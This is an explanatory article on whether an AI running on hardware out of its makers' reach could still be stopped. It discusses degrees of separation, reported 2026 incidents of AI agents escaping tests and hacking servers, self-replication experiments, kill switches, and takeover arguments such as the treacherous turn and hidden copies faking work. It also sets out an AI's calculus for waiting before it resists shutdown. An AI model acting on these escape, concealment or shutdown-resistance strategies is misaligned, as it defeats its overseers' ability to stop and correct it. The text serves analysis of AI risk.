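# Whether an advanced AI could still be stopped, or merged with, once it runs on hardware people cannot reach

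## What it means for an AI to be out of its makers' reach

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, so it acts only while a machine runs it. The companies that make the most capable systems run them in data centres they own or rent, so they can normally stop a system by ending the program or turning off the machines. Separation is the state in which an AI runs on hardware that its makers can no longer switch off. It would remove the makers' last resort if everything else about the system went wrong.

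People disagree on what would follow. Some think humans could always stop an AI, because it would depend on power stations, chip factories and human workers wherever it ran. Others think people could stop it only before it got away. Some want people to merge with the machines, for instance through devices that link the brain to a computer, and others expect a very capable AI to leave, perhaps for space. The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, but much of the disagreement depends on ordinary facts about computers.

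### What a running AI needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. To produce text, a processor combines the input with the weights to generate one token (a word or piece of a word), then repeats this for the next. It has to read weights again for every token, and a disk is too slow for this, so they must be in fast memory close to the processor.

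The first thing to work out is therefore how much memory the model needs. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). A single data-centre processor has roughly 80 to 290 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, so the parameters alone would fill four of the largest processors or thirteen of the smallest, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. In practice, running it takes a server with about eight such processors, or several servers connected together. One such server draws around ten kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens, and nearly all of that becomes heat, which fans or pumped water must carry away. A model with three billion parameters, stored the same way, takes up 3 GB and fits in a phone's memory.

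Running the large model from the phone's storage would be slow. At 3 GB a second, the phone would need more than five minutes to read 1 TB once, and a model that used all its weights for each token would take that long to produce each word or so. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which shortens the wait but doesn't make the file smaller.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its makers have published its weights so that anyone can copy and run it. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up over 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, which fits a format of two bytes per parameter (about 1.5 TB). The same article describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a model of 26 billion parameters across fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each. The boxes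 could run the model by pooling their memory, but they produced only 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes.

Memory and processors are useless without electricity and cooling. A model can run offline, but without a network connection it can affect only its immediate surroundings. Fans, disks and power supplies fail, and somebody has to replace them with parts made in factories. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) groups such needs into five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to function on a global scale, though some of them alone might keep it running in one place. He reached the list by reasoning and has not tested it on any system. It is still useful because people might be able to withhold each item.

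### Five degrees of separation

Separation comes in degrees, which differ in who could still cut off what.

1. Copies on other people's ordinary computers. The AI runs on a rented cloud server, a company's hacked machines or a private workstation. Its makers cannot turn these off. The owner can, and so can the hosting company or the electricity supplier, while the internet provider can cut the connection. The trouble lies in finding the machine and in persuading or compelling whoever holds it, possibly in another country.

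2. Copies spread over many devices with no central point. This resembles a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that work together under someone else's direction, except that here the directing program would live on the devices themselves. Owners can unplug or wipe their own devices, manufacturers can close the security holes, and network operators can block traffic. No single act ends the whole. Anthropic gave this absence of a central switch-off point as a reason why self-copying models would be hard to shut down, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported in October 2026.

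3. Hardware that machines build, power and repair without human labour. Suppliers and workers lose their hold here, because the AI no longer needs anything they could refuse it. (If such a system could also multiply, it would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient: it would carry on if every human died.) People could still use force against the power plants, factories and cables, all of which stand in some definite place.

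4. Hardware physically out of reach, as in space. Operators on the ground can stop transmitting to it, launch companies can refuse to carry spare parts, and a few states have weapons that can hit satellites in low orbit. Nobody can walk up to the machine and unplug it.

5. Speculative hardware that people might not recognise as a computer. Nobody has built any. People cannot deliberately cut the power to something they have not identified, although every known kind of computer takes in energy and gives off heat, so there would presumably be something to look for.

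An AI need not pass through these degrees in order. A data centre that people built and launched into orbit would be at degree 4 even while it relied on them for every spare part, and it would probably fail within years even if nobody attacked it. In that respect, it would be weaker than an AI at degree 3 on the ground.

An AI can also be out of its makers' reach while someone else can still stop it. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the makers can no longer switch off that copy, which is strictly a case of degree 1. But the person who chose to run it can close the program. The worrying cases are those where an AI got onto the machine, or stays on it, against the wishes of the people responsible.

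### How far any system has got

As of the start of December 2026, no publicly known AI system had gone beyond experiments and short incidents at degrees 1 and 2 in that troubling sense, and degrees 3, 4 and 5 were still hypothetical.

In the best-known incident, in July 2026, an AI system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. There they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full administrative control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*,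 uses this attack as his running example and sorts rogue activity into four types. Breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment have both happened. Full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside are, in his account, still hypothetical but perhaps near. On that reading, the attack only partly meets degree 1, because the agents ran commands on other people's machines but no model established itself there.

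There are only trials at degree 2. Tom's Hardware noted that in Anthropic's experiments of October 2026, GLM-5.2 set up working models on eight simulated devices, but that these were much smaller models of a different make, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Models small enough for cheap devices completed parts of the process but struggled to complete all of it.

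Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the gap may close quickly. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting botnet, which would fully meet degree 2. Sceptics reply that the July agents pursued goals that humans had set. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, who holds that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. His point is more about the agents' motive than about whether they were out of reach, since an agent that leaves its test to complete an assignment has still left. But motive affects what happens next, because an agent trying to pass a test has no obvious use for a hidden copy of itself once the test is over.

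In November 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence had caused a series of technology outages. IBTimes UK traced the outages to a router installation at the Federal Aviation Administration, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a warning scale on which Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production systems. The July attack seems to belong at Level 2.

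### Loss of control, and whether it must be permanent

Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control" rather than "separation", and they differ on how lasting the loss has to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", in the wording that Gruetzemacher quotes. The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". Neither version requires the loss to be permanent, since one that people could reverse at ruinous expense would qualify. Gruetzemacher emphasizes the word "or". He argues that costly cases call for a response plan, while for impossible ones the only useful work is making sure beforehand that they cannot arise.

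RAND, a research organisation, uses a broader definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, loss of control might be brief. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader still, referring to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller text given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists self-replication and deception among the possible sources.

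The two wordings can classify the same incident differently. In a playbook on the subject from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss a coding system that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably fits the European wording, because users could not reliably direct the system, but it falls outside the 2025 Safety Report's wording, because they regained control easily.

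Apollo's own scheme has three grades. "Deviation" means some harm that people can contain fairly easily, and "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that they can contain with difficulty. Only the top grade, "Strict", requires permanence, and the playbook equates it with human extinction. To arrive at these grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then plotted each scenario by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

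However, they used the same money figure for persistence as for severity. The two therefore always match on their graph, which has no place for an AI that stayed out of reach forever while doing little damage. That is a serious gap here, because an AI at degree 4 might do exactly that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) handles this better by treating permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people survive, possibly in material comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes.

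Other official usage tends to refer to short-lived incidents. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, described a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* discusses this definition alongside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs and investigators found no resulting harm. Such incidents are worth counting, but the term "loss of control" is best kept for the graver case, in which an AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

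Losing control of an AI is different from being separated from the hardware it runs on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says that in July OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. If so, the company lost control of machines it owned.

### Stopping, overseeing and communicating

Part of the confusion comes from the word "control", which writers on the subject often leave undefined, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. The word can cover at least three abilities. Stopping an AI means ending its operation by any physical or technical means. Overseeing it means judging what it does well enough to correct it. Communicating with it means only exchanging messages.

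People can fail to oversee a system even when they have the power to stop it. In the July attack, the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. For nearly a week after the break-in, the company did not know it had anything to stop. Tests before release offer limited help because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Poor oversight can also leave people unable to stop a system. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

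Conversely, a model's makers may know that it is causing harm and still be unable to stop it. If a copy runs on a stranger's server, for example, they might be able to read a complete log of what it does but have no way to shut it down, or to correct it if it accepts no instructions from them.

Being able to communicate with an AI does not guarantee that people can oversee it or shut it down. An AI on a spacecraft might answer every radio message for years. People could reason about its replies and perhaps bargain over them, but the replies could be false, and people who could not check them against the machine's behaviour would not be overseeing it. They could shut the machine down by radio only if its builders had included a shutdown command and the AI had left it working.

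## The view that it can always be stopped

The idea that people could control a cleverer machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised it in a BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?* He said that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people could perhaps keep it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not vouch for this method, and his sentence begins "Even if we could". His point is that humanity would still "feel greatly humbled". In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he saw "no question of the machines dying" and thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

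People could certainly have stopped the machines of 1951. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes the computer designer Maurice Wilkes, one of the speakers, as saying that the electronic digital computers then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand. Wilkes's own machine at Cambridge had 3,000 valves, and in its early days it typically failed every few minutes, so it would soon have stopped without anyone intervening.

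### The argument and the people who make it

The strongest form of the argument rests on the premises that every mind needs a physical machine and that every machine able to run an advanced AI today depends on people for power, parts and repair. The conclusion is that people can stop any AI by withholding these things, even if they cannot outthink it. The argument is attractive because the AI's intelligence seems not to matter. A chess program that beats every grandmaster still stops when someone cuts its power, and making it better at chess would not change that.

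In *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a report by the news agency AFP published by NDTV, Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, says that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. But if an AI spread a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, he says people would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device". Thierry Poibeau, of the French research centre CNRS, says in the same report that nobody controls AI as a whole, but that people can shut down a particular system if they control the machines and services it depends on.

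Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, is more exact about where the limit lies. He distinguishes three levels of system, which Boursorama's *Environnement confiné, "kill switch", conséquences* sets out:

1. The system stays inside an environment that its operator controls. An emergency stop is then "theoretically and practically possible".
2. The agent has permission to act on other software, files or machines. It becomes harder to stop everything, especially actions that the agent has already set off.
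3. The system has extended its activity across several other systems. The task is then less to switch it off than to work out what to cut first.

So Abbass fully backs the claim only for a system that has stayed where its operator put it. His levels depend on how far an AI's actions reach, whereas the degrees of separation depend on who can turn off its hardware. An agent at his second level may run entirely on its maker's own servers. The maker can shut it down immediately, but a program the agent started on someone else's machine may keep running.

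The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more confident than either of them, and for a different reason. He has argued against machine takeover since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised an essay of his that gave five reasons, beginning with the claim that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power. Progress since then has weakened that argument. He later argued, in Faster, Please!'s *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, that the physical world is "very complicated" and that there are too few robots for an intelligence on the internet to have much effect outside it. He makes exceptions for nuclear missiles connected to the internet and for engineered viruses, and would deal with them by guarding the weapons and regulating the laboratories.

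His main example is from Ukraine, where Russian hackers shut down part of the electricity grid in 2015. Engineers restored power within a few hours by bypassing the computers, which shows that people can sometimes defeat an attack without finding the attacker. But this worked because the grid had equipment that staff could operate by hand, and because the attackers were human.

Lee developed the argument in an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, writing that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources", and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. In the discussion below the essay, he responded to Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, in which Holden Karnofsky compares a large population of AIs to a huge number of highly skilled humans on another planet, attacking civilisation through the internet alone. Lee grants the AI a trillion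 dollars and the remote labour of a million workers, then asks how it would build an army. He argues that a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A deserted island would need ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment. He concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

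This is a strong argument that an AI starting from nothing could not conquer humanity. It is a weaker argument that people could always stop an AI, because one that only tried to keep running would not need an army or a factory permit. Lee also accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

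### From the chip plant to the power station

How much leverage people have depends on who controls the things a server needs to keep running. Control is most concentrated in chip manufacturing. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory those processors use. Ajeya Cotra, in her discussion with Lee, calls TSMC the bottleneck for making AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a study that identifies chips as the best "choke point" for containing dangerous AI, partly because so few companies supply them. It names Nvidia, AMD and Intel, although Nvidia and AMD outsource their manufacturing, and Google also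 designs AI chips.

Money alone would not let an AI replace these companies. According to a post at AI Impacts, a research group, engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies may train AI systems on the engineers' knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable.

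Control is divided among more owners further down the chain. A few cloud companies own many of the largest data centres, but universities, governments and thousands of smaller firms own servers that could run a large model. Electricity comes from many power stations with different owners. A local network operator can usually cut off a building's power, and if the building has backup generators, somebody can stop the fuel deliveries.

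Cutting the links in the supply chain that few actors control takes effect slowly. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. If every chip plant closed tomorrow, each processor lasted exactly six years, and people had bought the existing stock in equal yearly batches over the past six, half of the stock would still work after three years. An AI that needed only one server with eight processors could outlast most of that decline, particularly if it had spares. Cutting the electricity works in seconds, or as soon as the generators run out of fuel, but only on a building that someone has already identified. Restricting the supply chain is therefore a poor way to stop an AI that is already running, though it works well for limiting how large one can grow.

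Some proposals would make control at the chip faster. One, in a study that HotHardware describes, is to build a remote shutdown into the hardware so that regulators could turn off chips running a misbehaving system. This would do nothing about chips already sold without it, and a hacker who gained access could turn off everyone else's. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, wants governments to control computing power as they controlled uranium. The comparison works for preventing a dangerous system from being built, since that takes a great deal of hardware in one place. It works less well for stopping a finished model, which needs far less hardware to run.

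AI Impacts instead concludes from the same chain that an AI that killed everyone would probably be killing itself. It might hope to run the whole chain alone, but it could not be confident without testing its skills, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or enslave the workers it needed, but they are many and live all over the world. If it didn't care about its own survival, it would have less reason to seize power. A commenter objects that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies, such as stockpiling processors. Even if the reasoning holds, it gives an AI a motive to keep people alive and working, and an AI with that motive could still refuse to let them switch it off.

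### Noticing, finding and being willing

The dependence argument shows that stopping an AI is physically possible for as long as it needs human labour. The conclusion that people could always stop it also requires assuming that they would notice in time, could find the machines, and would be willing to accept the losses that stopping it would cause.

An AI that does nothing conspicuous is hard to notice. OpenAI took nearly a week to detect July's break-in on its own side, and according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in every one of ten trials. Lee replies that anything dangerous on a global scale needs construction, deliveries and staff, all of which people see. That is convincing for an army of robots, but not for a copy of a model on a rented server, where its activity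 looks like any other customer's.

The machines running the largest models are easier to find because those models need specialised servers. But many thousands of such servers do ordinary work, so an electricity bill does not distinguish a suspicious one. Papernot says that if an AI has spread as a worm, people would have to deal with every device, but he offers no quick way to do it.

Willingness may be the weakest of the three. Papernot expects that cutting off computing power will become harder as institutions come to rely on AI, because doing so would also stop their legitimate services. The dependence argument covers only the machine's reliance on people, while Papernot describes people's reliance on the machine. The authority to act is also incomplete. A US bill that would make AI companies build shutdown mechanisms, and let the Department of Homeland Security use them when necessary,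 had stalled by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that an off-switch means having the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop. He said "We're not there yet" about the ability to agree on a halt and enforce it, according to the testimony on openparliament.ca.

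Stopping an AI could also be difficult because it needs only some people's labour, not everyone's consent. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Those people could stop AI by refusing to work, but a power-station worker doesn't know which computers the electricity powers. One reader of Lee's essay made a similar point about warehouses, where staff already follow software instructions on what to pick and pack, so a rogue AI controlling the software could send goods anywhere without their knowing. Lee called it a good example but had trouble seeing how it would lead to taking over the world. Cotra worries that once automation reduces the number of people an AI needs to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep it going.

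How badly each premise fares depends on the degree of separation.

| Where the AI runs | Would people notice? | Could they find the hardware? | What would they have to be willing to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other people's ordinary computers | Perhaps late, as the owner may not know | Usually, if hosting and network companies help | Persuade or compel the owner, possibly abroad |
| 2. Many devices with no central point | Probably, once it has spread | Many of the devices, but perhaps not all | Cut off or wipe devices that people use |
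| 3. Hardware that machines build, power and repair | Probably, as mines and factories are hard to hide | Yes | Attack the plants, since the AI needs no human supplies |
| 4. Hardware in space | Yes, if they saw the launch | Yes, by tracking its orbit | Withhold spare parts and wait, or use a weapon |
| 5. Hardware nobody recognises as a computer | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Unknown |

An AI spread across ordinary devices is hard to stop even though it still depends on people for everything. If machines maintained their own hardware, people could find it, but it would no longer be true that every machine depends on people. Lee doesn't dispute this, but he thinks machines will need people for a long time, and puts the chance of full independence within 20 years at less than 10 per cent.

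## The view that it can be stopped only before it gets away

Lee and his critics largely agree that today's AI could not keep running for long without people. They disagree on whether people could use that dependence to stop a capable system after it had escaped from its makers. Some writers think it would be too late by then, and that people must deal with a dangerous AI before it escapes.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised an early version of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he considered machines that act too fast for people to gather the information they would need to interfere. He warned that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He cited the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener's machine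 doesn't resist anyone, and the fault lies in its instructions. Later writers also considered machines that have their own reasons to prevent interference.

### The argument in four premises

The modern argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent with lasting goals has a reason to keep people from stopping it, whatever those goals are.
2. If it is capable enough to foresee how people would react, it will cooperate until it can resist successfully.
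3. Once it runs on hardware that people cannot switch off, it can copy itself, gather resources and prepare without interruption.
4. The first time people fail to contain such a system may therefore be the last.

The argument for the first premise is that survival is a means to other goals. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It can't prove any while switched off, so a plan that keeps it running scores better than an otherwise equal plan that doesn't. This doesn't require a fear of death, and the same holds if the goal is to cure a disease or make paper clips. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals are served by the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation and acquiring resources.

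Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of success if it resists now and a chance *P* if it waits, but there is a chance *q* that people will replace or retrain it in the meantime. If replacement is as bad for its goal as defeat, waiting is better whenever (1 − *q*) × *P* is greater than *p*. With a 5 per cent chance now, a 90 per cent chance later and a 50 per cent risk of replacement, waiting gives the AI a 45 per cent chance of success. If the risk of replacement is 95 per cent, waiting gives it only a 4.5 per cent chance, and it does slightly better to act at once. This calculation leaves out the option of cooperating permanently, which might suit an AI whose goals people mostly serve already. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to resistance the "treacherous turn". If it is possible, an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is only weak evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

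Bostrom also named what the AI would be waiting for: a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely, which takes much more than being hard to switch off.

The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue in the magazine Nautilus that pulling the plug on a superintelligence would fail for two reasons. It would exist in the cloud in many copies, so nobody would know what to unplug, and it would foresee every attempt to cut its power. But as long as one company controls all the data centres that hold the copies, that company can turn everything off. And foreseeing an attempt isn't the same as defeating it, just as a losing chess player can often see checkmate coming but can't prevent it.

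Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely most on the fourth premise. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) separates the time before an AI is able to kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, under conditions that no test reproduced. They compare this problem to that of space probes, which engineers cannot retrieve for repair if something breaks after launch. They conclude that governments should halt the development of superintelligence everywhere.

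If a failure is final, people have to succeed with every such system, not just the first, so the common summary that they have only one chance understates the difficulty. If developers build 100 such systems and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting away for good, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Bostrom's AI wins because it is far cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky argues in an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could win by numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

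He takes his figures from a report by Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, and imagines such a system arriving around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

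The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using that estimate with the same training figure would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He also counts only operations, although each copy needs memory for the text it is working on. Still, 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would be a formidable workforce.

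Karnofsky accepts that these copies would start out on servers that people can turn off, and says they would need a "headquarters" where they could run servers and factories safely. They might use persuasion, payment or blackmail to get people to rent property for them, which would look like any other human business. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and fake evidence that they were doing its work. He thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could then find plenty of unused capacity to rent or hack.

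Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative, and he assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together. His essay asks only whether they could win, and he leaves their motives to other essays. An AI that slipped out to a stranger's server would leave behind the training hardware, and with it nearly all of those 300 million copies. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AIs that quietly take over their maker's data centre, where they would already have the hardware.

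### Warnings in 2026 that time is short

Several people in the field said in 2026 that the point of no return was close, but their claims differed.

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a safety group that had just shown models copying themselves between deliberately vulnerable computers when he spoke to The Guardian in May. He said the world would soon reach a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because such a system could copy its weights to thousands of computers, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. This is the plainest statement of this section's view, although Ladish gave no date. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in the same article, thinks even moderate monitoring would make such copying much harder, because a model's huge file would stand out on a company network. His objection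 doesn't address what people could do once a model had escaped. Other outside experts, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment resembles Karnofsky's faked data centre on a very small scale. A company that discovered such a group on its own machines could still turn it off.

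In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as badly aligned with human wishes as the ones that attacked Hugging Face that July, but more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months (March to September 2027) such a swarm could create an internet-wide botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to grow after that if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. He did not say that the botnet would be impossible to remove, or that it would end humanity.

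His remedy is also milder than that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He wants companies to slow down, and thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman did not adopt Amodei's dates in that remark.

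### Goals that may not last

All of this assumes that the AI has persistent goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei disputes that AI models must focus single-mindedly on one coherent, narrow goal. A model with many loosely connected tendencies might resist shutdown in one conversation and accept it in the next. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that staying in operation can be useful for other ends, but that this depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues.

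Defenders of the argument reply that they gave reasons to expect coherent goals rather than simply assuming them. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, and an agent that gives up at the first obstacle can't do that. Training therefore favours persistence, and a system that persists through ordinary obstacles may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. This seems right, but it supports persistence within a task better than it supports a goal that outlasts the task. An agent could resist interruption until it finished an assignment and have no goals afterwards.

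The July attack shows persistence of this limited kind. The agents kept attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them, and Amodei writes that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Such sacrifice is consistent with the argument, which predicts that agents will protect their goal. If survival matters only as a means to that goal, an agent has no reason to protect its own run when its copies can carry on the work. To stop a group like that, people would have to stop all of it.

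Laboratory studies don't show how common such behaviour is. Palisade Research says most of them are "existence proofs", which show that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions but reveal little about when and why it does. A model may behave well because it shares its makers' values or because it knows that someone is testing it.

### Learning from early failures

An AI that waits for a better opportunity has to hide its intentions, and AI systems so far have often been caught. Fortune (2026) describes an analysis of 180,000 transcripts that found 698 cases, about one per 258 transcripts, in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. The agents in July didn't wait for a better opportunity. If dangerous tendencies appear in systems too weak to do lasting harm, developers can study and correct them. Amodei thinks this has only recently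 become possible. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas today's models are a "gold mine" of information on what goes wrong.

The record has a selection effect, though, because people detect only the systems that hide badly. It therefore can't prove that no system is waiting, nor is it evidence that one is. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people may quickly go from "not fighting" to "fighting" once they see a chance of winning together.

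Correction also requires people to act quickly on what they see. The July agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that members of Congress then demanded urgent action. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company. It has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI.

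The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that promise absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer to what Amodei means. He thinks the driver has to stop. Amodei responds to the general case for stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two disagree more about whether people can learn fast enough while development continues than about whether early failures teach anything.

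### AIs on the human side

Other AI systems might help people deal with an escaped AI. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Defenders could use them to search for hidden copies of the escaped AI and to repair security holes as fast as an attacker found them.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs does not help if their goals differ from those of humans and they are willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Research on "peer preservation", which Fortune also covered, gives some reason to take this seriously, because models protected other models from shutdown. But his reply works only if most AIs would change sides. If most stayed loyal, the defenders would have the advantage by his own arithmetic,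 because they would have nearly all the hardware and could run far more copies than the escaped system.

The objection and the reply both depend on how reliably developers can give AIs the goals they intend. Using many copies of one model as guards adds little safety if the escaped AI is the same model, because the guards probably share its flaws. Guards from several developers would be better, though similar training methods might give them similar flaws.

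### What getting away would change

Parts of the argument would be stronger if a copy of the AI were beyond its makers' reach. They couldn't retrain it, so its goals would be lasting, though only in the sense that its weights would keep whatever tendencies they contain unless the copy changed itself. The risk of replacement in the earlier calculation would also fall, making it less risky for the AI to wait, and it could prepare without its makers watching.

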